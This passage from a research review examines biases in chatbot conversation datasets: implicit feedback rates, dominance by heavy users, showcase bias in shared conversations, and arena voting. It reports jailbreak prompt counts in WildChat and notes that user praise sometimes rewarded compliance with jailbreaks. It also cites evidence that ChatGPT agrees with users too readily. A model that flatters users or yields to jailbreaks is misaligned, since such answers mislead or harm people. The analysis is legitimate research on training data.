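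Zhao and colleagues also searched WildChat for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of text circulating online, and found 9,845 uses. Even if no user sent more than one of the seven prompts, fewer than 1,300 users sent them, or under 1% of WildChat's users. The most common prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. The search missed jailbreak attempts that people worded themselves, so 9,845 is a minimum.

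For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt whenever the moderation tool flagged something the user had written. By that measure, 4.4% of conversations with seven of the models included an attempt. This figure is probably too high, because a person can make a sexual or violent request without trying to get around any rule.

### Repeated and automated prompts

A script can make a rare request look common by sending a chatbot thousands of messages from one template. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found two clusters full of prompts that followed the same template, and suspected that people had used scripts to submit them in batches. They left the duplicates in and warned that the topic shares might not reflect real use.

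WildChat could have the same problem because its chatbots were free and didn't require an account. A month with many more conversations didn't necessarily have more users, so anyone comparing months should first remove near-identical prompts and count the IP addresses that sent the rest.

But repetition alone doesn't prove that a prompt came from a script. One WildChat user began almost the same fan fiction story thousands of times over several months. Among the ten most prolific fiction users, about 85% of conversations opened with a prompt very similar to another by the same person. Gupta and colleagues think that some of these users were dissatisfied with the results, but that many enjoyed reading new versions of a story.

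Repeated requests within a conversation are hard to interpret as implicit feedback. Researchers usually treat them as a sign that the first answer failed, but someone who wants ten versions of a story may ask again because the first one was good.

A script that sends only one message can't provide implicit feedback, because it never replies to the answer. Such automated traffic would distort the apparent mix of topics more than the feedback, but it would make feedback look rarer than it is among real people.

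### Why an IP address is a poor stand-in for a person

Both corpora estimate the number of users by counting IP addresses. People in the same family, office or university may share an address, and one person may use several by connecting from different places. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed mid-conversation, and had to relax their matching rules to piece those conversations together. Someone using a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer, may also appear to be in the wrong country.

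Gupta and colleagues tried to account for people who used more than one address by merging addresses in the same state or region that had sent very similar prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users, 22% fewer. But the method misses people who sent different prompts from each address, and it can wrongly merge strangers who copied the same template.

These errors affect any attempt to count each person equally. If a developer capped the feedback from each address, a prolific user with ten addresses could contribute ten times the limit, while fifty students behind one university address would share a single limit. Still, a rough cap would reduce the influence of WildChat's most prolific users. A developer couldn't apply one to the published version of LMSYS-Chat-1M, because its records contain the conversation, the model's name, the language and the moderation results,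 but nothing that identifies the user.

Neither website required visitors to register, so the researchers had no profiles showing users' age, gender or education. WildChat does include each user's approximate location, browser details and scrambled IP address. Zhao and colleagues removed names and contact details from the conversations to protect privacy, so developers cannot guess gender from first names the way OpenAI did. A developer could reweight WildChat by country, but not by age or gender. Even after reweighting, the few visitors from Nigeria, for example, would still be people who had found a site for machine-learning developers.

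### How often users react to an answer

Three groups have searched these corpora for implicit feedback, and their estimates of how common it is differ greatly. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, a researcher read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the team then used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to search for feedback automatically. Liu and colleagues labelled a small random sample from WildChat by hand. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 nine signs of satisfaction to look for, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the answer.

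| Study | Conversations with more than one user message | Method | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback* | 223 from LMSYS-Chat-1M | Read by hand | 35% |
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback* | 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mixtral | 45% |
| *Naturally Occurring Feedback* | 1,000 from WildChat | Mixtral | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 from WildChat | Read by hand | At least 88% |
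| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 from WildChat | GPT-4 with 18 signs | 13% |

Some of this variation is error. Mixtral labeled 134 pieces of feedback in the 223 conversations and the human reader labeled 101, but only 58 matched. Shi and colleagues' method agreed moderately well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. But most of the gap between 13% and 88% probably comes from different definitions of feedback. For example, someone who replies "now add a section on costs" might be pointing out an omission or just taking the next step.

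These percentages all exclude conversations with a single user message, since they have no later message in which the user could react to the answer. Such conversations make up about 59% of WildChat and two thirds of LMSYS-Chat-1M. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with two across the whole corpus. Implicit feedback therefore comes disproportionately from people who have long conversations.

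Most of the feedback in these collections is negative. Mixtral labeled about 15 negative examples for every positive one in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Shi and colleagues found 3.4 dissatisfied messages for every satisfied one in WildChat. In ChatGPT, however, OpenAI's classifier classified more messages as satisfied than dissatisfied. The products and the definitions of positive and negative feedback both differ, and a developer's choice of definition could change whether the same conversations appear to contain mostly praise or mostly complaints.

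*Naturally Occurring Feedback* checked its method only on English conversations, so the method may miss more complaints in Russian and Chinese than in English. Conversations in those two languages make up a quarter of WildChat.

### Which requests draw praise

Liu and colleagues found reasons to be cautious about learning from praise. From each corpus, they took 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random. In both corpora, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests.

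In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were on average the clearest and most demanding, which suggests that users were thanking the model for handling a hard task well. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise were the poorest, and many were jailbreak attempts in which the user encouraged the model to continue, so praise there can reward harmful answers.

Complaints were less suspect, because users seem to have complained mainly about poor answers rather than safety rules. Models refused fewer than 3% of the requests in every group, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Liu and colleagues chose these prompts by automatic detection, which missed most feedback, so the results describe complaints and praise that are easy to recognise.

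### Whether training on the feedback helps

*Naturally Occurring Feedback* reports that models trained on praised answers beat their original versions in most comparisons. To test whether the praise mattered, the researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on about 8,400 praised answers and another on the same number of random conversations. Three automatic judges preferred the copy trained on praised answers to the original model in 70–78% of cases, and the copy trained on random conversations in 64–75%. Much of the gain therefore came from training on chatbot conversations in general, and the praise added three to six points.

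Liu and colleagues got weaker results. They first trained two small models to produce more answers like the praised ones and fewer like the criticised ones. After training on feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the models, Vicuna-7B, didn't improve on a test of short questions, and its score on WildBench, a harder test built from real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

They then asked GPT-4o-mini to write better answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint included and once with only the request. Models trained on the answers written with the complaint did better in three of four comparisons on the short questions, but worse in all four on WildBench, by 4 to 20 points. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

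Shi and colleagues report larger benefits. GPT-4 summarised what each dissatisfied user wanted and wrote a new answer to match. The researchers then paired this with the answer the user had complained about. Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on a standard test that adjusts for answer length. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplies the preferences, raised it to 32.5%. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher on the same test when trained on UltraFeedback (40.6%) than when trained on the pairs based on user complaints (39.4%). The two datasets contain different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of users' complaints.

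To capture the majority view in their own test, Shi and colleagues sorted users' requests and preferences into 70 clusters and chose the examples in each that were most like the others. A model could therefore score well while ignoring preferences that few users share. If one prolific user supplied most of a cluster, the test would also count that person's taste as the majority view.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier tests underestimated feedback because automatic judges can't recognise its benefits. They asked models to improve answers that had drawn real complaints. A larger model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while a smaller one did so 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without. When only the answer written with feedback resolved the complaint,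 an AI judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their reward model preferred the answer written with feedback 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. A reward model given only the request can therefore penalize what the user later asked for.

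For the 2026 evidence, another language model judged whether each answer had resolved the complaint, and its judgments agreed poorly with human labels on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested rewriting rather than training, so they haven't shown that a model trained on this feedback would do better on new requests.

Their most important result for reward models may come from a data preparation step. They asked a language model whether each complaint should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and it answered yes for only 47.9%. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal need rather than pointing out a fault. If a developer treats such replies as general corrections, the reward model will learn to score vegan recipes higher even for people who never asked for them, and the users who reply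 most will have the most influence on its defaults. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the language model's decisions, but complaints about tone or length are harder to classify because many users or very few may share them.

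## Heavy users compared with occasional users

On many websites a few people do most of the posting, a pattern known as participation inequality. Jakob Nielsen, a website design consultant, gave a rule of thumb for it in an October 2006 column, which Slade (2007) reposted in *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*. He wrote that about 90% of the users of a typical online community only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the content. If feedback on chatbots followed this 90-9-1 rule, a reward model would learn mostly from 1% of users.

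### Where the 90-9-1 rule comes from

Nielsen's best evidence came from Whittaker and colleagues, who studied more than two million messages on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The most active 3% of posters wrote 25% of the messages. The 19,000 frequent posters wrote as many messages as the 580,000 infrequent ones, so judging opinion by counting messages would give each frequent poster about 30 times the weight of an infrequent one. Nielsen's other examples were rougher. On Wikipedia, 1,000 people made about two thirds of the edits, and on Amazon, a book that had sold thousands of copies had 12 reviews.

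The exact numbers don't hold everywhere. Van Mierlo (2014) tested the rule in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* and found that very few researchers had done so before. *User-Generated Online Health Content* reports that in one online group for people giving up smoking, 84.7% of those who registered and visited never posted, which is close to Nielsen's 90%. But *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group in which 59.7% of the 774 members posted or commented. Even there, ten people started 42% of the posts. The share of members who stay silent seems to vary much more between groups than the tendency for a few contributors to dominate.

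The rule also fits chatbots imperfectly. People can read a forum without writing anything, but everyone who uses a chatbot has to ask it something, so the closest equivalent to a silent reader is someone who never rates an answer. Among the Google programmers in the earlier study, as many as a third rated at least one response in nine weeks, far more than the 10% Nielsen's rule predicts. Silent users may have opinions too. Churbuck (2006), in *Participation Inequality*, noted that many readers of his blog never commented but told him what they thought in person or by email.

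Nielsen suggested getting more people to contribute by making contributions a side effect of something they already do. His example was Amazon's recommendations, which draw on what customers buy. Implicit feedback works similarly, because a user can contribute just by continuing the conversation. But it still overrepresents people who have more conversations.

### What heavy users of Bing Copilot do differently

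Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared heavy and occasional users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, using anonymised conversations from its English-language interface in 2024. They excluded anyone who appeared between January and March, so that most remaining users would be new, and drew two samples from April to September.

One sample contains 175,061 conversations, about 1,000 from each day, and represents overall traffic. The other contains every conversation that 11,905 people had in those six months. The researchers picked about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days. Most people used it on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have included hardly any heavy users.

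The researchers classed people as low-activity if they used Copilot on 1–10 days and high-activity if they used it on 26 or more. GPT-4o-mini labelled the topic of each conversation.

| Topic | Low-activity users | High-activity users | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | +3.8 |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | +2.9 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | +1.5 |
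| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | +1.4 |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 9.2% | 0.0 |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | −2.0 |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | −2.3 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | −3.9 |

The last row covers general questions about devices and the internet, so heavy users wrote more code but asked less about technology in general. They also had more conversations per day of Copilot use, sent more messages per conversation and wrote longer sentences. The number of active days therefore understates how much more they used it.

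If heavy users and occasional users each accounted for half of all conversations and reacted to the same share of answers, then on the figures above, heavy users would supply about 64% of the feedback on programming but only 27% of the feedback on travel. A developer who loses occasional users' feedback is therefore more likely to have a coverage gap in travel or home repair than in code. Hicke and Tomlinson measured what people ask about, not which answers they prefer, so their results can't show aggregation bias.

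High-activity users also seemed to complete their tasks more often than low-activity users. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the difference was 19.3 points for summaries, 15.1 for translations and conversions, and 3.6 for simple factual questions. This evidence is weak because two researchers who labelled 300 WildChat conversations agreed on only 62% of them (a kappa of 0.25), and the model's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other. Many of the researchers' disagreements concerned conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi". Heavy users may therefore have had higher completion rates because they asked for something more definite, not because Copilot served them better.

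Bing Copilot is also unusual because many people used it as a search engine. In April 2024, simple factual questions made up 62.4% of conversations, and requests for a particular website made up another 5.3%. Heavy and occasional users of ChatGPT may differ in other ways. Microsoft also identified users by their logins and cookies, so a heavy user who often cleared their cookies could look like several occasional ones.

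### Habits from the first conversations

Most of the gap between heavy and occasional users was there from the start and did not come from practice. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and task completion rose by at most 2%. The differences between activity levels were about ten times as large, and people who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations.

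The mix of requests in Copilot's overall traffic changed about three times as much as individual users' habits did. Between the first and last ten days of the study, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The researchers traced these changes mainly to new users, whose habits differed from those of earlier users. Later users had less time to accumulate active days, so some people who behaved like heavy users were probably counted in the low-activity group. If so, the gap between the groups is larger than the study measured.

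These findings cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that longtime Claude users get better results because they have learned better habits. Practice may still help more with Claude than it did with Copilot, since someone looking up a fact has less to learn than someone managing a large coding project.

Copilot users also used it for about 10–30% fewer topics and purposes in the last quarter of their use than in the first. A heavy user may therefore give a lot of feedback on a few kinds of request and almost none on the rest.

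People's phrasing settles quickly as well. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of WildChat conversations, separating what each user asked for from the words around the request, such as "please" or "can you help me". They measured how similar the messages were using a program that turns text into numbers. Among regular users, the number of different requests kept rising steadily, while the number of different phrasings rose quickly at first and then almost stopped increasing. According to the formulas they fitted to their data, a user's first 20 conversations contain about 14 kinds of request but only three or four kinds of phrasing.

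Early wording also tends to persist. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This could mean that early attempts set a habit, or that polite people are polite throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a regression that gives each person a baseline tendency to use the word, and early use still had a large effect. But the regression assumes that this baseline is unrelated to what the person wrote in the first five conversations, which would be false if the second explanation were right. The researchers say that their data can't support causal claims.

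Each person's messages became more alike over time, without becoming more like other people's. So if a handful of heavy users supply most of the feedback, a reward model may learn those people's habits rather than a style that heavy users share. These habits can also change, as when 246 people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on WildChat and their phrasing became noticeably more varied again. But these people chose to switch, so switching might not have changed other people's phrasing.

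### How WildChat compares with Bing Copilot

Researchers often use WildChat as a record of how people talk to chatbots. To see how typical it is, Hicke and Tomlinson compared its mix of requests with Bing Copilot's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of topic i in the two groups, and mᵢ is their average. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and largest if the groups have no topics in common. Suppose one group's requests are 80% coding and 20% travel, and the other's are 20% coding and 80% travel. Each topic's average share is 50%, and the divergence is 0.19 with natural logarithms.

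The researchers reported these values for WildChat, where "purpose" means the kind of task, such as translation or a factual question:

| Compared with | Purpose | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity Copilot users | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| High-activity Copilot users | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat is closer to Copilot's heavy users on both measures. The reported values are probably Jensen–Shannon distances, which are square roots of the divergence, because the published topic shares for low-activity users of the two services give a divergence of about 0.08, and its square root, 0.29, almost matches the reported 0.28. Taking square roots doesn't change which groups are closer.

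On the same square-root scale, Copilot's low- and high-activity users are only about 0.14 apart by topic. WildChat therefore differs more from Copilot's heavy users than Copilot's occasional users do, so it is a poor sample of either group.

Among WildChat's low-activity users, 14.5% of conversations concerned programming and 21.6% creative writing, both well above the figures for heavy Copilot users. The difference therefore does not come only from WildChat's most active users. If a developer capped the number of conversations taken from each WildChat user, the few prolific fiction writers would count for less, but the remaining conversations would still come from an unusual group. Hicke and Tomlinson think the site's location on Hugging Face attracted many of these proficient users. Some people who look like occasional users may be heavy users whose IP address kept changing.

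Automated use also distorts the data. In WildChat-4.8M, 39% of conversations shared their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. The most common opening, instructions for a playful character in a game's group chat, appeared 200,698 times. Most of this traffic came after August 2024, so the researchers used only earlier conversations in their comparison. The number of IP addresses jumped at the same time, so counting each address once wouldn't remove the distortion.

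### How much activity comes from a few people

Before comparing the two services, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 IP addresses from WildChat because they probably belonged to shared networks. Each was linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. They made up 0.17% of addresses but held 677,000 conversations, about 21% of the total.

Those 3,099 addresses don't represent 3,099 heavy users. Shared networks would explain a mixture of languages or countries. But the limit of 161 conversations would also exclude a single very active person, such as the user who started nearly the same fan fiction thousands of times, or anyone running a script. The 21% therefore includes shared networks, very active individuals and scripts in unknown proportions.

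Zhu and colleagues also rely on IP addresses, but their data give a better estimate for people. They counted 2,032 core users, each with at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days. These users started 59,017 of the 211,414 conversations in the dataset, or 28%. Based on how many conversations the other users had, the core group was at most about 6% of all users.

| Where | Most active group | Share of activity |
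|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 3% of posters | 25% of messages |
| Wikipedia | 0.003% of users | About two thirds of edits |
| Narcolepsy group on Facebook | 1.3% of members | 42% of posts |
| WildChat, conversations that open with a request | At most 6% of users | 28% of conversations |
| WildChat, English fiction | 2% of people who asked for fiction | Over 80% of fiction conversations |

The two WildChat rows suggest that use can be much more concentrated within one kind of request than overall. Emotional conversations with ChatGPT show a similar pattern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to detect signs of emotional engagement, and found them more often among what it calls power users than in a comparison group. But among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly wrote in English, most showed each sign rarely or never. The signs appeared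 regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Since relationships and personal reflection make up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages, a small number of people could supply much of the feedback on how a chatbot should respond to someone who is lonely or upset.

### From heavy use to heavy feedback

The chatbot studies measure how much people use chatbots, and only infer from this that heavy users give a lot of feedback. The 2023 survey of ChatGPT users found a link between daily use and rating, but this may only be because daily users have more chances to rate. The published version of WildChat contains no ratings.

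Heavy users might give feedback less often per conversation than occasional users. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people settle for answers that are good enough and stick with what they know, which gives them little reason to press a rating button. People with a settled routine may also have fewer surprises to complain about. But heavy users are more likely to have noticed the buttons, and their longer conversations give them more chances to correct an answer.

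Heavy users have so many more conversations than occasional users that a modest difference in feedback rates wouldn't cancel the gap. WildChat's core users averaged 29 conversations each, while everyone else averaged about five at most. Core users would have to give feedback less than a fifth as often per conversation to contribute no more per person than the others.

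## Conversations that users chose to share

A person who has hundreds of conversations with a chatbot may share only two or three. Researchers can easily collect these because people post them on websites and social media. Developers have trained language models on such conversations. But people tend to share conversations they find impressive, funny or useful rather than typical ones, a skew known as showcase bias.

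### How sharing works as a filter

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, but someone who shares a conversation judges the whole of it worth showing. Most failures drop out, because few people want to show a friend how a chatbot misread a spreadsheet, though they may well share an absurd mistake. Routine tasks such as rewording an email drop out because nobody else would care, and people have obvious reasons to keep medical or family matters to themselves. For any kind of conversation:

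share of shared conversations ∝ share of all conversations × sharing rate

Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations are routine and 100 are funny, and people share 1% of the routine ones and 10% of the funny ones. They would share nine routine conversations and ten funny ones, so funny conversations would make up 53% of the shared set, compared with 10% of all conversations. Researchers can rarely measure these sharing rates because they don't see the conversations that stayed private.

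### ShareGPT and Vicuna

The best-known collection of shared conversations came from ShareGPT, a browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations with a click. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that ShareGPT gathered over 400,000 conversations, about 90,000 of which became a public dataset before the service closed the interface for accessing them.

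The Vicuna Team (2023) downloaded about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had published on ShareGPT, removed some inappropriate or low-quality ones, and trained Meta's language model LLaMA on the rest to make a chatbot called Vicuna. The training loss covered only ChatGPT's answers, so Vicuna learned to imitate them. This stage involved no reward model, but ShareGPT's users still influenced Vicuna by choosing what to ask and which conversations to publish.

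Users who shared their conversations also affected later data, because Vicuna was trained on those conversations and produced many of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who trains on complaints from that corpus is therefore partly using people's reactions to Vicuna.

ShareGPT's conversations are overwhelmingly in English. They average 3.5 turns, compared with 2.5 in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, perhaps because people are more likely to share a long exchange than a quick question. Neither the Vicuna Team nor Zhao and colleagues say what share of ShareGPT's conversations were about coding, writing or other tasks.

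Zhao and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Llama-2 7B, on the opening requests from different datasets and measured how well each copy predicted those in the other datasets. The copy trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT's requests better than any other copy except the one trained on ShareGPT itself. When the researchers mapped requests by meaning, WildChat overlapped almost completely with ShareGPT but also covered areas that ShareGPT didn't. People therefore seem to share the same kinds of requests that others make in private, but leave some kinds out.

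### Screenshots on Twitter

Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, studied ChatGPT screenshots that people posted on Twitter (now X) in 14 languages between the chatbot's release in November 2022 and early May 2023. One program found images whose main colours matched ChatGPT's background, and another extracted the text, which gave 507,714 exchanges. Sharing a screenshot is even more selective than sharing a whole conversation, because the user can crop out everything except the best answer.

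One researcher drafted six categories from 300 examples, and five people then sorted 6,553 exchanges, roughly the same number from each language. The five agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84). The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to WildChat, where users hadn't picked out conversations to show anyone. The classifier was moderately accurate (0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect).

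| Kind of request | Twitter, 14 languages (labelled by hand) | WildChat, average of 14 languages | Twitter, Russian | WildChat, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 35.6% | 41% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Preference | 26.4% | 16% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| Support | 22.0% | 36% | 22.2% | 30.6% |
| Dialogue | 6.3% | 4% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Humour | 4.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Other | 4.9% | 2% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

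"Search" covers factual questions, including those about code. "Preference" covers requests for opinions, advice or recommendations, and "support" covers requests for help with work or creative writing. Most requests under "other" are about the chatbot itself.

The two Russian columns make a fairer comparison because the classifier labelled both. (The dialogue and humour figures for Russian Twitter come from the paper's counts, which don't match its printed percentages of 4.3% and 6.1%.) Search and preference requests were each about as common on Twitter as in WildChat, so the ten-point gap in preference requests across all languages may be partly due to the different labelling methods. But humour was about five times as common on Twitter, and questions about the chatbot itself also seem to have been more common there. If Russian Twitter users had private conversations like those in WildChat,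 they would have been about seven times as likely to post a humorous exchange as a request for support.

WildChat is an imperfect stand-in for private use. Murayama and colleagues found that over half of its roughly 15,000 German conversations began with the same request for ten keywords. Similar repetition could inflate the support category in Russian, but it wouldn't explain the gap in humour. Even without support requests, humour would make up less than 1% of the remaining Russian WildChat data. Screenshots from VKontakte, a Russian social network, had a similar mix to those on Twitter, with 21% support and about 3% humour.

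Differences in what people share can also be mistaken for differences in how they use chatbots. Murayama and colleagues conclude that Chinese speakers mainly use chatbots for search, while Italian speakers tend to use them for creative writing and problem solving. In WildChat, however, search made up 43% of conversations in both languages, and support was more common in Chinese (36%) than in Italian (30%), so the two groups may differ more in which conversations they share than in what they ask chatbots.

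Only 37 of the 6,553 hand-labelled exchanges (0.6%) concerned users' personal lives, as one would expect if people keep private matters off Twitter.

### Public links to ChatGPT conversations

Private matters are much more common in conversations that people share by link. ChatGPT lets users create a link that displays a conversation without their username. De Vynck and Merrill studied such conversations for The Washington Post in *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (November 2025). They downloaded 93,268 conversations that the Internet Archive had saved between June 2024 and August 2025, and analysed the 47,000 that were mainly in English. About half of the full set was therefore in other languages, a much larger share than in ShareGPT.

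The reporters had people sort 500 conversations by topic and used OpenAI models to classify 2,000, following methods from OpenAI's studies. About 10% of the conversations involved emotions, and more than 10% were abstract discussions of subjects such as politics or physics. Abstract discussions, factual lookups and practical tasks each made up a larger share than in OpenAI's study of ordinary use, so other kinds of request must have made up a smaller share. Writing is probably one of them, though this is a guess based on how much of it is routine editing.

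OpenAI puts emotional messages at under 3% of the total, as Gizmodo noted in its coverage of the Post's findings. With 2,000 conversations, sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between this and the Post's figure. Different definitions might explain it, since the Post counted conversations in which users asked ChatGPT about its own feelings or called it "babe". The Post also classified whole conversations, while OpenAI classified single messages. A long conversation with one emotional moment could therefore count as emotional for the Post, while OpenAI would usually count few of its messages as emotional.

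The choice of categories alone can greatly change the results. Willison (2024) reports in *4th August 2024* that an earlier Post analysis of 458 WildChat queries classed 21% as creative writing or role play and 15% as work. Zhao and colleagues used a broader category for writing help, which covered most of WildChat's English conversations. A comparison of shared and private conversations is therefore convincing only if researchers label both with the same method.

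Many people who create a link don't mean to publish the conversation. The Post found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers in the collection, as well as a draft police report that named the user's children. In July 2025, OpenAI removed an option that let search engines find shared conversations, saying that people had made some conversations public by accident. People who send a link to a lawyer or a sister are sharing for a practical reason rather than to show off, which may help explain why emotional conversations were fairly common among the links but personal ones were rare in Twitter screenshots.

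De Vynck and Merrill also found that ChatGPT began its answers with variations of "yes" or "correct" nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". They present this as evidence that ChatGPT agrees with users too readily. Some of the imbalance could arise if people prefer to share conversations in which the chatbot agreed with them. Either way, a model trained to imitate these conversations would learn to agree often.

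### ShareLM and a different form of consent

With ShareGPT, a conversation stayed private unless the user chose to publish it. ShareLM, a Chrome extension from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, shares conversations by default. Once a user has installed it and accepted the terms, it records every conversation on the chatbot sites it supports, including ChatGPT, and displays a banner with a button to pause recording. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete any of them. The extension then uploads the rest, and a program tries to remove names and other identifying details before the researchers publish them.

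This should reduce showcase bias, because a dull or failed conversation stays in the collection unless someone bothers to remove it. Users will still tend to remove private conversations. A larger bias probably comes from who installs the extension, since few people would add software to their browser to give researchers their conversations.

ShareLM gives each user a random ID, so a developer could limit how much any one person contributes. Users can also choose to rate conversations and give their age, gender and country. With enough users, researchers could use this data to find out which groups rate conversations most.

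The ShareLM extension had few users in 2024. The ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations, but most come from existing datasets such as WildChat. In a test with ten people, half said they had used the extension's menu to rate or delete conversations. That group is too small to show how often users delete conversations, or which ones they delete.

### What training on shared conversations does

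How showcase bias affects a reward model depends on how the developer uses the data. Suppose a developer treats each share as a vote of approval, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. The chance that someone shares answer y to request x can be written as

P(shared) = a(x) × b(x, y)

Here a(x) is how shareable the request is, and b(x, y) is how much the answer adds to or subtracts from that. A model trained to predict shares across all requests learns both parts, so it could score a mediocre joke above a correct answer about tax. If the developer compares only answers to the same request, a(x) cancels out. But b(x, y) can still mislead, because a ridiculous answer may be more shareable than a correct one. The developer would also have few comparisons for routine requests, so the data would cover them poorly.

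The published experiments trained chatbots rather than reward models. The Vicuna Team used GPT-4 to compare chatbots on 80 questions. GPT-4 rated Vicuna above both LLaMA and Alpaca, another chatbot based on LLaMA, on more than 90% of the questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples generated by an older OpenAI model, and Vicuna was also trained on longer texts. Vicuna's advantage could therefore come from better answers to imitate or from longer texts, rather than from people's choices about what to share.

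Zhao and colleagues trained a model called WildLlama on WildChat, using the same code and settings as Vicuna. GPT-4 gave WildLlama an average of 6.35 out of 10 on a standard set of questions, compared with 6.13 for the 7B version of Vicuna. This suggests that developers can train a good chatbot without conversations that users chose to share. But WildChat also differs from Vicuna's training data in languages, topics and users, and a gap of 0.22 points is small.

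None of these experiments separates showcase bias from the quality of the answers. A better experiment would pair each shared conversation with an unshared one by the same user, on the same kind of task, with the same chatbot and from about the same time. Researchers would then train one model on each set and test both on ordinary requests, including the routine ones that people rarely share.

If the model trained on shared conversations did better, the reason might be that people share good answers. The researchers could check by having judges rate every answer without knowing which ones users had shared, then repeating the training with pairs of equal quality. Any remaining difference would be due to showcase bias. The researchers could also train two reward models on the same pairs and test them on choices the same users made in private. OpenAI may already have the conversations for such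 a study, since it runs the sharing feature and stores users' chats. ShareLM could support a smaller version if it asked contributors to mark the conversations they had also shown to someone else.

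## Public voting sites where visitors compare models

An arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Shared conversations usually lack this comparison because they contain only one answer to each request. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023.

### From a vote to a ranking

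Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site works:

1. A visitor types any prompt they like.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then chooses one of four buttons: one for each answer, "tie", or "both are bad".
4. The site reveals which models wrote the answers.

Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a famous company. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. Because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. It doesn't correct for some people voting more often than others, so the ranking is event-weighted.

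A vote for one answer also gives a developer a ready-made training pair. When LMSYS (2023), the group that ran the site, released 33,000 conversations with votes, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. *Arena owns model feedback loop*, investor research from Sacra, says that Arena also uses votes to train products that decide which model should handle a request.

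### Who votes on Chatbot Arena

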